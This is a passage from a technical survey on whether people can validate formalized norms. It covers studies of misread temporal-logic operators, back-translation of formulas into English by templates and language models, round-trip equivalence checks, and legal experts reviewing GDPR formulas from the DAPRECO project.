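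On a finite trace, X requires that a next step exists. Under `G(request → X answer)`, a robot therefore breaks the rule if a user asks something at the last step of the log, because there is no next step in which to answer. A weaker version of X avoids this, but many answers in the follow-up required too many or too few steps. Another, unanticipated mistake was to read `X X R`, which means "red is on two steps from now", as "red is on at each of the next two steps".

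### One trace or all traces

Matching traces was the easiest of the tasks in the follow-up, and the reason is worth spelling out because it affects how anyone should organize a review. Take the formula `G(R → F B)`, "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", and a trace of five steps in which the last step repeats for ever. A patient person can work out the answer from right to left, one row at a time:

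| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on | red | none | blue | red | none |
| `F B` | true | true | true | false | false |
| `R → F B` | true | true | true | **false** | true |

The last row contains a "false", so the trace violates the formula. Finding this took no imagination, because the trace was given and each entry followed from the ones already filled in.

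A reviewer judging the formula itself has many possible traces to consider. With three lights there are 8 possible states at each step, so there are 8⁵, or 32,768, traces of this shape alone. She needs only one bad trace to reject the formula, but to approve it she has to be confident that there are none. People think of only a few traces, and if none of those is bad, they can't easily tell whether no bad trace exists or they stopped too soon. This alone would push a busy reviewer towards approval.

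The capture-the-flag participants did worse than those who matched traces, partly because their task was harder. They also had three answers to choose from instead of two, and most of them had no training in logic. Siu and colleagues defend their version as closer to practice, since they think an operator is more likely to check a list of rules than to work through many individual traces. That is a plausible description of how people work now, but the comparison suggests that, where possible, a program should search for awkward traces and a person should judge them one at a time.

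### Experiments with the Z notation

Researchers studied how people read formal specifications before anyone tested LTL in this way. Some of this earlier work used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic that software engineers use to describe a program's states and operations. According to Siu and colleagues, experiments by Vinter and colleagues in the 1990s found that computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about Z specifications. They often used shortcuts that work in ordinary conversation, such as matching bias, in which people treat a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule, even if the rule does not apply to it.

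When a specification referred to things in the real world, participants reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. This is a concern for norms because almost every symbol in a formalized norm stands for something familiar, such as consent, distress or a curtain. A nurse who knows what the curtain rule is supposed to achieve might read that purpose into a formula that doesn't contain it.

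In Vinter's experiments, years of experience with formal methods best predicted whether people interpreted specifications correctly. Short courses helped people read the specifications but not interpret them correctly. If the same is true of temporal logic, an afternoon of training won't do much to help the ethics committee interpret formulas correctly.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) reported more encouraging results. Students in a class on specification and verification interpreted the symbols of Z correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues reply that these students were studying the subject at the time, and that the highest figure was for recognizing symbols. Validation requires much more than recall, and the students scored lower on questions that went beyond it.

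### Attempts to teach

If inexperience is the problem, practice might help. The LTL Tutor, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) present in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, is a free website that drills people on the misunderstandings found in the earlier studies. It generates a formula and puts it into English, and the learner has to pick the formula from a list. One sentence requires a locomotive's headlight to be on, at once or later, every time its engine is running. The right answer is `G(engine → F headlight)`. The wrong options include:

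- `engine → F headlight`, for people who forget that a rule without G covers only the first step.
- `G(engine → headlight)`, for people who drop the "eventually".
- `F(engine → headlight)`, for people who confuse "always" with "eventually".

When learners choose a wrong option, they see a trace that shows the difference. Once they have made at least five mistakes, the website explains their most likely misunderstanding.

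By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Leaving out G was again the most common error. The percentage doesn't measure how well people understand LTL, because the tutor gives learners more questions of the kind they get wrong. The average user answered only about nine questions, and Prasad and colleagues report how people used the tutor, not whether they improved. The tutor also has no exercises in putting formulas into English, the task closest to a reviewer's, partly because a program can't reliably mark free text and partly because people had done well at that task in the earlier study.

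The wrong options could help a tester who needs alternative versions of a norm, since the tester could make the same alterations to the formula. Deleting the G from the curtain rule, for example, is a more realistic mistake than swapping two symbols at random. The nurse would then judge a scenario where the user first asks at 9:05, and her verdict would show whether the G belongs in the rule.

Siu's group has also tried teaching. In a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, in which people work on the material themselves instead of only reading about it. They concluded that STL is, in the words of their title, "Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)".

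### From coloured lights to norms

None of these experiments was about norms; the tasks involved flags, lights and a toy locomotive. The participants were students, researchers and members of the public, not people chosen for their knowledge of a law or a code of ethics. No formula contained an operator for obligation or permission, so the results can't show whether a reader would notice that a defeater cancels a duty without creating the opposite duty.

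Reviewing a norm could be easier than judging a capture-the-flag specification, because the reviewer knows the field, can compare the formula with the original text, and doesn't have to plan routes across a map. Siu and colleagues also wonder whether people whose job is to find rule violations, such as auditors and lawyers, would do better than people who write specifications. Studies with jurists address this more directly.

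Reviewing norms could also be harder than playing the game. The players all agreed on what counted as winning, whereas a reviewer may have to decide whether 25 minutes counts as prompt. She also has to look for formulas that are too strict, which the players mostly did not do. A set of norms may contain dozens of rules with exceptions to exceptions, while the game's specifications were much shorter. The 45% is therefore not a good estimate of the accuracy to expect from a lawyer or an ethicist.

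The misunderstandings of individual operators are more likely to carry over. G, F and U mean the same in a rule about consent as in a rule about a red light, and several of the mistakes seem to come from the ordinary meaning of English words. The first version of the test used "after" for X, and some students wrote "red after green" as they would in a sentence, which the software accepted as a formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help. A lawyer used to reading "until" in contracts may find it harder than a student does to accept that LTL's "until" requires the second condition to hold eventually.

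The bias towards approval probably carries over too, since it has appeared in three notations and with both trained and untrained people. A project that relies on human review should therefore give more weight to an objection than to an approval. A reviewer who objects can usually describe a bad case, and a program can check whether the formula allows it, while an approval gives the program nothing to check. It may help to ask reviewers "How could the robot obey this rule and still do something you would object to?" instead of "Is this formula right?" For future experiments, Siu and colleagues propose letting people choose the correct specification from several and showing them example runs beside the formula.

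## Translating formulas back into natural language

If people misread formulas, engineers can give reviewers ordinary text instead. A program translates the finished formula into English, and someone who knows the norm compares the translation with the original wording. This is called back-translation, and people also use it to evaluate machine translation between human languages. The reviewer doesn't need to know logic, but the English text has to mean the same thing as the formula, and the reviewer has to notice where it differs from the norm.

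### The curtain rule in template English

The simplest method gives each logical operator a fixed English phrase:

| Formula | English |
|---|---|
| `G A` | At every moment, A |
| `A → B` | if A, then B |
| `A ∧ B` | A and B |
| `¬A` | it is not the case that A |
| `F≤30 A` | within 30 minutes, A |

Someone also writes a phrase for each symbol, such as "the user is underdressed". The program then works from the outside in. For the first curtain formula, it prints "At every moment", finds an "if ... then" statement inside the G, prints "if", translates the left side, and continues until only symbols remain:

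*At every moment, if the user asks for the curtain and it is not the case that the user is underdressed, then within 30 minutes, the robot opens the curtain.*

Version 4, with the condition reversed, becomes:

*At every moment, if the user asks for the curtain and the user is underdressed, then within 30 minutes, the robot opens the curtain.*

A nurse who compares the second sentence with the care home's rule should see at once that something is wrong. The template is already useful, because no automatic check of the formula alone could find this fault.

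Translating formulas back is less effective at revealing a missing G, the most common mistake in the LTL experiments. Without the G, the sentence only loses the words "At every moment", and "if the user asks for the curtain ..." still sounds like a standing rule. The program would have to print "At the first moment only" to make the mistake visible.

Other differences disappear because English has no brackets. In the next table, the template produces the same sentence for both formulas in each row. The last row uses an extra template that prints `¬B → A` as "A unless B".

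| Template English | Two formulas that produce it | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| the user asks and it is not the case that the user is underdressed and the lamp is on | `request ∧ ¬(underdressed ∧ lamp)` and `request ∧ ¬underdressed ∧ lamp` | A dressed user asks with the lamp off. Only the first formula is true. |
| within 10 minutes, the robot signals and within 20 minutes, the robot opens the curtain | `F≤10 (signal ∧ F≤20 open)` and `F≤10 signal ∧ F≤20 open` | The user asks at 9:00, the robot signals at 9:10 and opens at 9:25. Only the first allows this. |
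| the robot greets the user and the robot opens the curtain unless the user is underdressed | `greet ∧ (¬underdressed → open)` and `¬underdressed → (greet ∧ open)` | The robot ignores an underdressed user. Only the second allows this. |

The first pair differs in the scope of "not", the second in when the 20 minutes start, and the third in how much the "unless" clause cancels. A better template can add brackets, indent the text, or write "within 20 minutes of the signal", but these changes make the text less like what a nurse normally reads, even as they make it more exact.

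The "unless" template causes a further problem, because a back-translation that returns to the norm's wording hides the choices that the formula's author had to make. After light editing, the first curtain formula becomes "whenever the user asks for the curtain, the robot opens it within 30 minutes unless she is underdressed". This is almost the care home's own rule, so a reviewer would probably approve it. But version 3, which lacks the prohibition, produces the same sentence, and most readers will assume the prohibition anyway. The sentence also doesn't show that the robot checks her clothes only when she makes the request.

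### A template for the GDPR

*Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* (Libal 2023) applies templates to two articles of the GDPR. Article 44 restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU and to international organizations. Article 45 allows a transfer if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. Libal formalizes these as a general prohibition with an exception, and his editor shows the English version of the formalization beside the original text.

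The raw output is clumsy. It lists a data processor, a data subject, personal data and a destination, and then prohibits the transfer. A second sentence adds that the prohibition "does not hold in case of" an adequacy decision. Libal suggests that machine learning can tidy the wording, and he expects any errors to affect readability, not legal correctness.

His own tidied example gives some reason for doubt. Article 44 binds both controllers, who decide what personal data are used for, and processors, who handle the data on their behalf. The formula covers only transfers by a processor. The raw text mentions a processor, so a careful lawyer might notice that the controller is missing. The tidied text prohibits transfers without mentioning who makes them, so she would naturally take it to cover everyone. The tidying also changes "does not hold" into "is allowed", which turns a cancelled prohibition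 into an express permission. This is harmless here because Article 45 does grant a permission, but the same change could cause harm in another law.

Both texts also leave out the variables. The formula uses the same variable for the destination of the data and the country that the Commission approved. If someone typed two different variables instead, approval of one country could lift the ban on transfers to all the others, and the visible English would not change. In the version of the editor that Libal (2022) describes in *Do Lawyers use Automated Reasoning?*, readers can see the variables by hovering over the text, but they may not think to do so.

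### Sentences that are already formal

Restricted languages avoid the translation back into English. Their sentences look like English, but the grammar is narrow enough for software to convert each one into a single formula. SLEEC is one such language. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses another, in which engineers fill in fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and response. The curtain rule would be roughly "when request & !underdressed the robot shall within 30 minutes satisfy open", and FRET would generate the temporal formula from it.

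If the reader and the machine use the same text, nobody can introduce an error by translating it, but the reader must still know how the language defines its words. In FRET, "when" refers to the moment a condition becomes true. Suppose a call button stays lit for two hours and the user is dressed throughout. The FRET sentence requires the robot to open the curtain once. The formula with G requires the robot to open it within 30 minutes of every moment the light is on, so the robot would have to keep opening it.

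The logician Robert Kowalski designed Logical English, which lets people write logic programs as English sentences. Nguyen and colleagues list it among the languages that restrict their grammar so that each sentence translates unambiguously. Logic programs usually treat a statement as false when they can't prove it. Libal's GDPR rules also follow this convention, called negation as failure. Under it, "it is not the case that the user is underdressed" is true whenever no record shows that she is underdressed. If the sensor breaks, the robot therefore opens the curtain, although nothing in the sentence would lead a lawyer to expect that.

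### Language models and the round trip

Language models write the most natural English and need no templates. Much of the early work went in the other direction, from English to temporal logic. *nl2spec* (2023) linked each fragment of a formula to the words it came from, so that users could correct one fragment without redrafting the whole. In its user study, people could formalize ambiguous sentences efficiently this way, though correcting a formula while writing it is easier than auditing a finished one. Chen, Gandhi and colleagues published 28,000 pairs of English sentences and temporal formulas in *NL2TL* (2023). They trained models on versions with the subject-specific symbols hidden, so that the models would learn logical structures that recur across fields.

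As a precaution in back-translation, an engineer can also replace the symbols with neutral letters, have the model translate the formula, and put the phrases back afterwards. A model given version 4 with *underdressed* and *curtain* spelled out might guess the intended rule and describe that instead of the formula, which would conceal the fault.

But how can anyone tell whether the model's English matches the formula? The usual answer is a round trip:

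1. Translate the norm into a formula, φ₁.
2. Translate φ₁ into English.
3. In a fresh session, without the norm or φ₁, translate that English into a second formula, φ₂.
4. Ask a solver whether φ₁ and φ₂ can ever differ in truth value.

The last step is the same search that finds distinguishing traces for scenario tests. If the solver finds a difference, at least one of the translations is wrong.

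Agreement proves only that the two formulas match each other. Suppose the first translation drops the curtain rule's exception for underdressed users and produces `G(request → F≤30 open)`. The model correctly describes this as "whenever the user asks, the robot opens the curtain within 30 minutes", and correctly translates that sentence back into the same formula. The solver reports that the two formulas are equivalent, but the robot would still open the curtain when the user is underdressed.

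A reviewer could still catch that error by comparing the English with the norm. A word misread the same way in every translation is harder to catch. Suppose the norm is "keep the curtain shut until the user is dressed". The model writes `¬open U dressed`, translates it back as "the curtain stays shut until the user is dressed", and turns that into `¬open U dressed` again. The formulas match, and the English matches the norm almost word for word. But LTL's "until" also requires the user to get dressed eventually, which the norm does not. The reviewer can miss this because the model uses "until" for the logical operator at every step, while the reviewer reads it in its ordinary sense.

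### One mistake or two

The starting point of the round trip matters a great deal. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, began with formulas that a program had generated, had a model translate them into English and back, and checked the result with a theorem prover. They argue that this test seldom passes a bad translation. Let p be the probability that the model describes a formula correctly, q the probability that it translates a description correctly, and h the probability that it happens to return to the original formula after a wrong description. The probability of a false pass is then:

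`(1 − p) × (1 − q) × h`

If p and q are both 0.9 and h is 0.1, this comes to one in a thousand. This calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, which is optimistic when the same model makes both. A false pass requires two mistakes that cancel out, because the test begins with the right answer.

A norm does not come with a formula known to be correct. If the model translates the norm into the wrong formula, then translates that formula into English and back without error, the test still passes. A model that misreads one norm in five but makes no later mistakes would pass every time, even though a fifth of its formulas would be wrong. The round trip is therefore better at showing that the English matches the formula than that the formula matches the norm. This still helps a human reviewer, who can use the English to check the formula against the norm.

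In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran the version of the roundtrip check that starts from a norm on 227 rules from two Texas codes, one on traffic and one on hunting, fishing and wildlife. They wrote the formulas in first-order logic, with a fixed vocabulary for each code. If the formulas disagreed, a language model decided which step had failed first, repaired it and redid the later steps, up to three times.

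| Rules | Model | Formulas equivalent at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 attributed nearly every failure to the first step, mostly because its instructions were to examine that step first. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures instead, equivalence rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

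These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. Because the repairs aim at agreement, a higher percentage may partly reflect formulas that share the same mistake. As an independent check, a smaller language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Across all the repair methods, it classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is correct, but limited evidence. The smaller model is also unreliable on legal text, so the 16% isn't an error rate either.

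Amrollahi and colleagues inspected the 26 rules that no repair method could fix and found that exceptions were one recurring cause. The model described a suspended duty as a positive statement, and the next translation reversed its meaning. This is a problem because exceptions are the part of a norm that most often needs review. They warn that even formulas that pass should not be used in safety-critical systems until a formal methods expert has reviewed them.

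*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a round trip is not always a reliable check on the first translation. The paper compares the English with the formal version clause by clause in both directions. In the curtain example, this should catch a dropped exception, but probably not the misread "until".

### Similar words and equivalent formulas

Some evaluations measure how similar the two English texts are instead of using a solver. Karia and colleagues show that texts with different meanings can still score high. When they changed "is raining today" to "is not raining today" in a sentence about the weather, the new sentence scored 0.74 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping words on which identical texts score 1. The template sentences for version 4 and the correct curtain formula also share most of their words. *VeriTrans* (2026) reports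 a similarity score for its round trips, but acknowledges that the procedure doesn't test whether the original text and the formula mean the same thing.

Testing for equivalence is much stricter. Karia and colleagues tested 17 models, and none preserved the meaning of even half the logical expressions with more than 20 operators, except for expressions in a simple format used for tuning the prompts. For comparison, the correct pair of curtain formulas has nine operators. Misplaced brackets were a common cause of errors. The models were from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Neither the expressions nor the Texas rules had temporal operators, so the results don't show how often a model would mistranslate G or U.

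Researchers can also compare a model's formulas with an expert's. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, did this for the complaints section of an Australian consumer code for telecommunications. By their count, the experts' version had 52 rules. GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code, one of the best set-ups, wrote 45. Of these, 41 had the same conclusion as one of the experts' rules, and 36 (80% of the model's rules and 69% of the experts') also had the same conditions. Every duty, permission and prohibition in the comparison had the right deontic label, so the difficulty lay in working out when each one applies.

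The code requires suppliers to explain their priorities to customers who are unhappy with the waiting time or who ask for urgent treatment. The experts' version left out the second group, and some models lost marks for including it. Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into the same logic. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after they agreed on a vocabulary. A formula that differs from one expert's may therefore still be a defensible reading.

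Two faults from the Australian study would be hard to spot in back-translation. Under the code, suppliers may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. One output contained the permissions but not the general prohibition on closing complaints. Its English translation would read "the supplier may close the complaint if the customer consents", and a reader would assume the prohibition was there. In other outputs, a permission depended on a symbol for "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but the rules for that clause never used the symbol, so the permission could never apply. This too would look right in English. A vacuity check could find this second fault, just as it finds the missing curtain button.

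### Whether reviewers would notice

Libal makes the strongest claim for back-translation. In his 2022 paper he argues that a legal expert can decide whether a formula is valid by comparing its back-translation with the original text, even if she knows no logic and had no part in writing the formula. In 2023 he adds that a good validation process should let the lawyer be accountable for the formalization, so she should at least be able to read what she signs off.

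His evidence comes from working with a German data protection consultancy, where first impressions suggested that the comparison helped. He also proposes an experiment in which legal experts would formalize a text with several tools and judge the results. The experiment would measure whether experts agree that a formalization is correct, but without planted errors, it would not show how many mistakes they miss.

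However, reviewers may approve a back-translation too readily because it is fluent. A lawyer who sees a formula knows that she doesn't understand it and may ask for help, but she may approve a smooth English sentence that resembles the law without looking for the case it gets wrong. The capture-the-flag experiment gives this worry some support, since an English format did not raise accuracy and players tended to approve faulty specifications. But the players had no original text to compare the specifications with, and the main advantage of back-translation is that reviewers can make that comparison.

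The GDPR study by Nguyen and colleagues is more encouraging. Its annotators found wrong exceptions in coherent rules. However, all six had experience with artificial intelligence and legal reasoning, and they read the structured rules and facts alongside a story, so the study did not test lawyers reading a back-translation on its own. Research in which jurists read hand-made tables of GDPR rules comes closer to such a test.

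A direct test would show lawyers each norm beside the back-translation of its formula, with errors planted in some of the formulas. One group would see clumsy template text and another would see polished text. If the polished group approved more of the faulty formulas, the worry about fluency would be justified. A useful third group would see a few example cases under each sentence. For the curtain rule, one case might read: "9:00, a dressed user asks. 9:05, she undresses. 9:30, the curtain is still shut. The robot has broken the rule." A nurse may well object to that verdict even if she accepted the sentence above it.

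## Studies of lawyers and ethicists reviewing formal norms

Researchers have seldom asked lawyers to review formal norms, and ethicists even less often. The few studies are also hard to compare, because "reviewing a formula" can mean any of three tasks:

- Judging an interpretation. Someone explains in ordinary language what the formula means, and the reviewer decides whether the law supports that reading.
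- Reading the formula. The reviewer works out what it means without relying on anyone's explanation.
- Predicting its consequences. The reviewer takes a particular case and works out what the formula requires in it.

Lawyers judge interpretations for a living, so they should be good at judging an explanation of a formula. But if the explanation misdescribes the formula, a lawyer can judge the explanation correctly and still approve the wrong rule.

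### The GDPR as 966 formulas

The most detailed studies of lawyers come from the DAPRECO project at the University of Luxembourg, which translated most of the GDPR into logic. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) reports 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. A constitutive rule is a definition, such as the rule that consent makes the processing of personal data lawful.

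The formulas use reified input/output logic. Each rule is a pair (x, y). A pair in the set O means "given x, y is obligatory", and a pair in the set P means "given x, y is permitted". "Reified" means the logic gives events and states their own names, so other parts of a formula can refer to them. For instance, the formula for "John wishes to be blond" has one name for John's being blond and another for his wishing it.

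Article 7(1) of the GDPR applies when an organization relies on a person's consent to process her data. That organization, the controller, must then be able to demonstrate that she consented. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, in *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, print a simplified version of the project's formula for this short rule. Here it is piece by piece:

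| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(RexistAtTime a1 t1) ∧ (and a1 ep ehc eau edp)` | At time t1, the four events or states named below all exist. |
| `(DataSubject w) ∧ (PersonalData z w)` | z is personal data about a person, w. |
| `(Controller y z) ∧ (Processor x) ∧ (nominates′ edp y x)` | y is the controller of z, x is a processor, and y nominates x. |
| `(PersonalDataProcessing′ ep x z)` | x processes z. |
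| `(Purpose epu) ∧ (isBasedOn ep epu)` | The processing is based on a purpose. |
| `(Consent c) ∧ (GiveConsent′ ehc w c) ∧ (AuthorizedBy′ eau epu c)` | w gives consent, which authorizes the purpose. |
| then `(RexistAtTime ea t1) ∧ (AbleTo′ ea y ed) ∧ (Demonstrate′ ed y ehc)` | At t1, y is able to demonstrate that w gave consent. |

The pair belongs to O, so the last line is a duty. In the project's files, each formula is also wrapped in LegalRuleML, a markup language for legal rules that makes it many times longer. Even computer scientists on the project understood a formula only after its author had explained it several times.

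### Two translations for lawyers

Bartolini and colleagues asked legal experts what made the formulas hard to read, and the experts named six obstacles. The project then dealt with four with software and two by hand.

| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A formula has little structure, and its many variables force the reader to jump back and forth. | Software replaces each variable with a description of its type and reorders the parts. |
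| Some terms come from a separate dictionary of privacy concepts, and others from the logic itself. | Someone rewrites the terms by hand. |
| The names of the terms follow no clear system. | Someone rewrites the names by hand. |
| The formula does not show whether it is an obligation, a permission or a definition, because another part of the file records this. | Software copies the information into the translation. |
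| A negation takes two parts, one of which states the negated fact as if it were true. | Software prints a negative sentence, or turns "obliged not to" into a prohibition. |
| One formula gives the content of a duty and another, almost identical, gives the person who bears it. | Software merges two formulas if their conditions are the same. |

The software's English is still close to the formula. For Article 7(1), it prints a nested list of conditions, that "at time :t1" a processor processes the data and a person gives consent, followed by the conclusion that the controller "is Obliged to AbleTo". Someone from the project then turns this into a table with seven rows: premise, conclusion, modality (obligation or permission), the concepts the article mentions, the concepts it doesn't mention, the context, and the overall meaning.

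The finished table is much easier to read, but partly because its rows for the premise and the conclusion repeat the wording of Article 7(1). A lawyer who compares those rows with the article is bound to find that they match. Only the last rows describe what the formula adds, in a long sentence about a processor "whom a controller controlling the personal data nominates". The table also leaves out the time t1, so a lawyer who sees only the table can't notice a mistake about time, however well she knows the GDPR.

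### Four evaluators rate their own understanding

In the first experiment, four legal evaluators, two of whom knew deontic logic, reviewed the formulas for Article 7(1) and for Article 5(1)(a), which requires organizations to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They saw each formula in LegalRuleML, in the automatic translation and in the hand-made table, and answered seven yes-or-no questions. The first five asked whether they could identify the premise, the conclusion, the modality, the concepts that the article mentions and the concepts that it doesn't. The sixth asked whether they understood what the formula means. The seventh asked them to rewrite the formula in their own words and say whether they had succeeded.

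| Version | "Yes", all four evaluators | "Yes", the two without logic |
|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML with comments | 39.4% | 0% |
| Automatic translation | 40.9% | 45.5% |
| Hand-made table | 97.7% | 95.5% |

Bartolini and colleagues conclude that the hand-made table is a good candidate for collecting legal feedback, but accept that they would need more evidence to call it readable. Their caution is justified, because all seven answers are the evaluators' opinions of their own understanding. Even for the rewriting task, the paper reports only whether the evaluators thought they had succeeded, not whether anyone compared their versions with the formula.

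The questions also favour the table, because five of them ask whether the evaluator can identify something that has its own labelled row. Anyone who can find the row marked "Modality" can answer "yes" to the question about modality. The automatic translation has no such labels. The figure for the two evaluators who didn't know logic rose from 0% with LegalRuleML to 45.5% with the translation, but the average for all four hardly changed. The two who knew logic must therefore have felt less able to answer about the translation than about the original LegalRuleML code.

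With four people, a few answers make a large difference to the percentage. The paper doesn't give the counts behind the 97.7%. It would fit 43 "yes" answers out of 44, but four people answering seven questions on each of two articles should have produced 56 answers.

### Four jurists judge the interpretation

A second experiment asked for legal opinions. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos (2019), in *An Agile Approach to Validate a Formal Representation of the GDPR*, recruited four jurists who knew data protection law. They compared the meaning of the same two formulas, as the tables presented it, with their own interpretation of the articles, and answered six questions:

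1. Does the formula have the same modality as the article?
2. Does it capture all the important legal concepts?
3. Does it capture all the important legal relations?
4. Is its interpretation correct?
5. Is the interpretation complete?
6. Is it to the point?

The jurists could also explain their answers, which produced eight documents, one per jurist for each article. The project used their comments on the less readable versions to improve the translations. Comparing the versions also helped show whether a fault lay in the formula, the software or the table.

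All four jurists confirmed the modality and agreed that the formulas captured the important concepts and relations. Most objections concerned presentation. One jurist found a formula redundant because it restated concepts from earlier articles. Another thought "Obliged to be able to" sounded odd, although the GDPR requires that the controller "shall be able to demonstrate" consent. In response, the project considered stating common background facts once for the whole GDPR instead of repeating them in every formula.

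The four jurists' unanimous answer about modality doesn't establish that the formulas were correct on that point. The 2019 paper introduces Article 5(1)(a) as an example of a constitutive rule, but the article sets out how organizations must process data, and Robaldo and colleagues describe it as making lawful processing obligatory. The paper prints only the formula for Article 7(1), so readers can't tell whether the jurists saw a constitutive rule, in which case all four approved a formula that doesn't match the article, or an obligation, in which case only the paper's description is wrong.

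The most interesting comment came in reply to the fifth question, which Bartolini and colleagues used to measure consistency, though it is about completeness. One jurist objected to "interchanged roles for the controller and the processor". Bartolini and colleagues thought the amount of information in the table had probably confused the jurist, and said the comment needed further analysis.

### A shop without a processor

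That further analysis is worth doing for Article 7(1). Suppose a small shop emails a newsletter to customers who have ticked a box. The owner keeps the addresses on her own computer and sends the newsletter herself. She is the controller and relies on consent, so under Article 7(1) she must be able to demonstrate that each customer consented.

The formula seems to impose no such duty on her. Its conditions include `(Processor x)` and `(nominates′ edp y x)`, and the nominated processor x processes the data. The owner has nominated nobody, so the conditions fail, and she would comply with the formula even if she lost every record of consent. In the terms used for the curtain rule, the trigger is too narrow and the formula is underspecified.

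This conclusion is an inference from the printed formula, and neither of the two validation papers discusses it. The formula might be right if "processor" is meant to include a controller who handles her own data, since it allows x and y to be the same person. But a processor under the GDPR acts on the controller's behalf, so few lawyers would read the word that way. Another of the 966 formulas might also cover the case.

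In the published knowledge base, the condition seems to be a habit rather than a slip in one formula. The formulas that Robaldo and colleagues print for Articles 6(1)(a) and 12(7) also require a controller who nominates a processor. The condition makes one rule too lenient, but it makes the formula for Article 6(1)(a) too strict. That article makes processing lawful if the person has consented, but the formula can't classify the shop's newsletter as lawful even though every customer agreed to it.

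The roles of controller and processor are also easy to confuse. Article 12(7) permits controllers to add icons to the information they give people about their data. In the formula, y is the controller, but when Robaldo and colleagues explain the formula in English, they introduce y as "a processor" and then describe the data as controlled by y. If the people who wrote the formulas can mix up the roles, a jurist who objects to the formulas may not be confused. The jurist complained that the roles were interchanged, not that a controller might have no processor. Still, the comment was about the right part of the formula, and someone who followed it up with an example like the shop could have found the problem.

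### An enforceable version of the GDPR

A group at ETH Zürich later found other faults in the same formula. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, want software to prevent GDPR violations just before they happen. Their enforcer, which resembles a shield, receives reports of a system's actions and can block some actions and order others. They use metric first-order temporal logic, which extends MTL with statements about every user or every piece of data. The logic also has an operator ONCE, which means "now or at some earlier time".

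They set four requirements for a formalized law:

- An enforcer must be able to guarantee compliance, if possible without interfering when there is no need to.
- The real system must be able to report, block and carry out the actions that the enforcer depends on.
- The formula must capture an acceptable interpretation of the law, and its authors must document exactly what each symbol means.
- Both technical and legal experts must be able to understand the formula.

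Software can check only the first requirement. Engineers judge the second, and the other two need lawyers. Hublet and colleagues therefore propose that a lawyer and a technical expert work through the law together. The pair agree on the symbols and their meanings before they write the formula, and then check both against the requirements. The technical expert then records which events the system can observe, block or cause, and runs the software. If no enforcer can guarantee compliance, the pair try to give the enforcer more control over the system. They change the formula, and then the symbols, only if that fails.

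They tried this on Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17, starting from an automatic conversion of the DAPRECO formulas. No lawyers took part. They report many problems, including symbols with unclear meanings, unused variables and mistakes about time, but give no counts, so the trial doesn't provide an error rate.

They discuss the formula for Article 7(1) in detail because lawyers had already reviewed it. They first object that the formula describes processing based on a purpose that consent authorizes, whereas the law refers to processing based on consent. The formula also doesn't record who receives the consent.

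Hublet and colleagues' more serious objection is that the formula requires the processing and the giving of consent to happen at the same moment, t1. The rule therefore doesn't cover a customer who ticks the box on Monday and receives the newsletter on Thursday. They say this contradicts the standard legal interpretation, and they fix it by putting ONCE in front of the consent. They had to reconstruct part of the logic's meaning from earlier descriptions, so the people who wrote the formula might dispute this reading. But the software's English translation also places the processing and the consent at the same time.

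Hublet and colleagues take these errors as evidence that the jurists' review was not strict enough. They suspect it failed because the symbols were undocumented and the logic represents time in a complicated way. A simpler explanation for the error about time is that the hand-made table contained nothing about time.

The corrected formula still has problems of its own. It keeps the condition that the controller nominates a processor, so it still imposes no duty on the owner of the shop. Hublet and colleagues also added a place for the recipient of the consent, but they filled it with x, who is the processor in this formula. Customers normally give their consent to the shop and may never have heard of the firm that sends its emails. These two points are again inferences from the printed formula. Three cases show the differences:

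| Case | Duty under Article 7(1)? | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm hired by the shop records the customer's address at the moment she consents. | Yes | Duty | Duty only if she gave her consent to the firm |
| The firm emails her a week after she consents. | Yes | No duty | Duty only if she gave her consent to the firm |
| The shop has no such firm and emails her itself a week after she consents. | Yes | No duty | No duty |

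A repair would let the duty arise whether the controller processes the data herself or nominates someone who does, and would record the consent as given to the controller:

`processes(y, z) ∨ (processes(x, z) ∧ nominates(y, x))`

The software that tests for enforceability rightly accepted the corrected formula. An enforcer can guarantee compliance with the formula by blocking the processing whenever the nominating controller can't demonstrate consent, but the enforcer would never block the shop.

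The project's modellers wrote the formula, jurists reviewed it, and logicians corrected it, but these faults remained. Apparently none of them thought of the shop without a processor. A reviewer can find that case without advanced logic by thinking of an ordinary business and working through the conditions one at a time. This is the task of predicting consequences, and none of the questions in the Luxembourg studies required the lawyers to do it.

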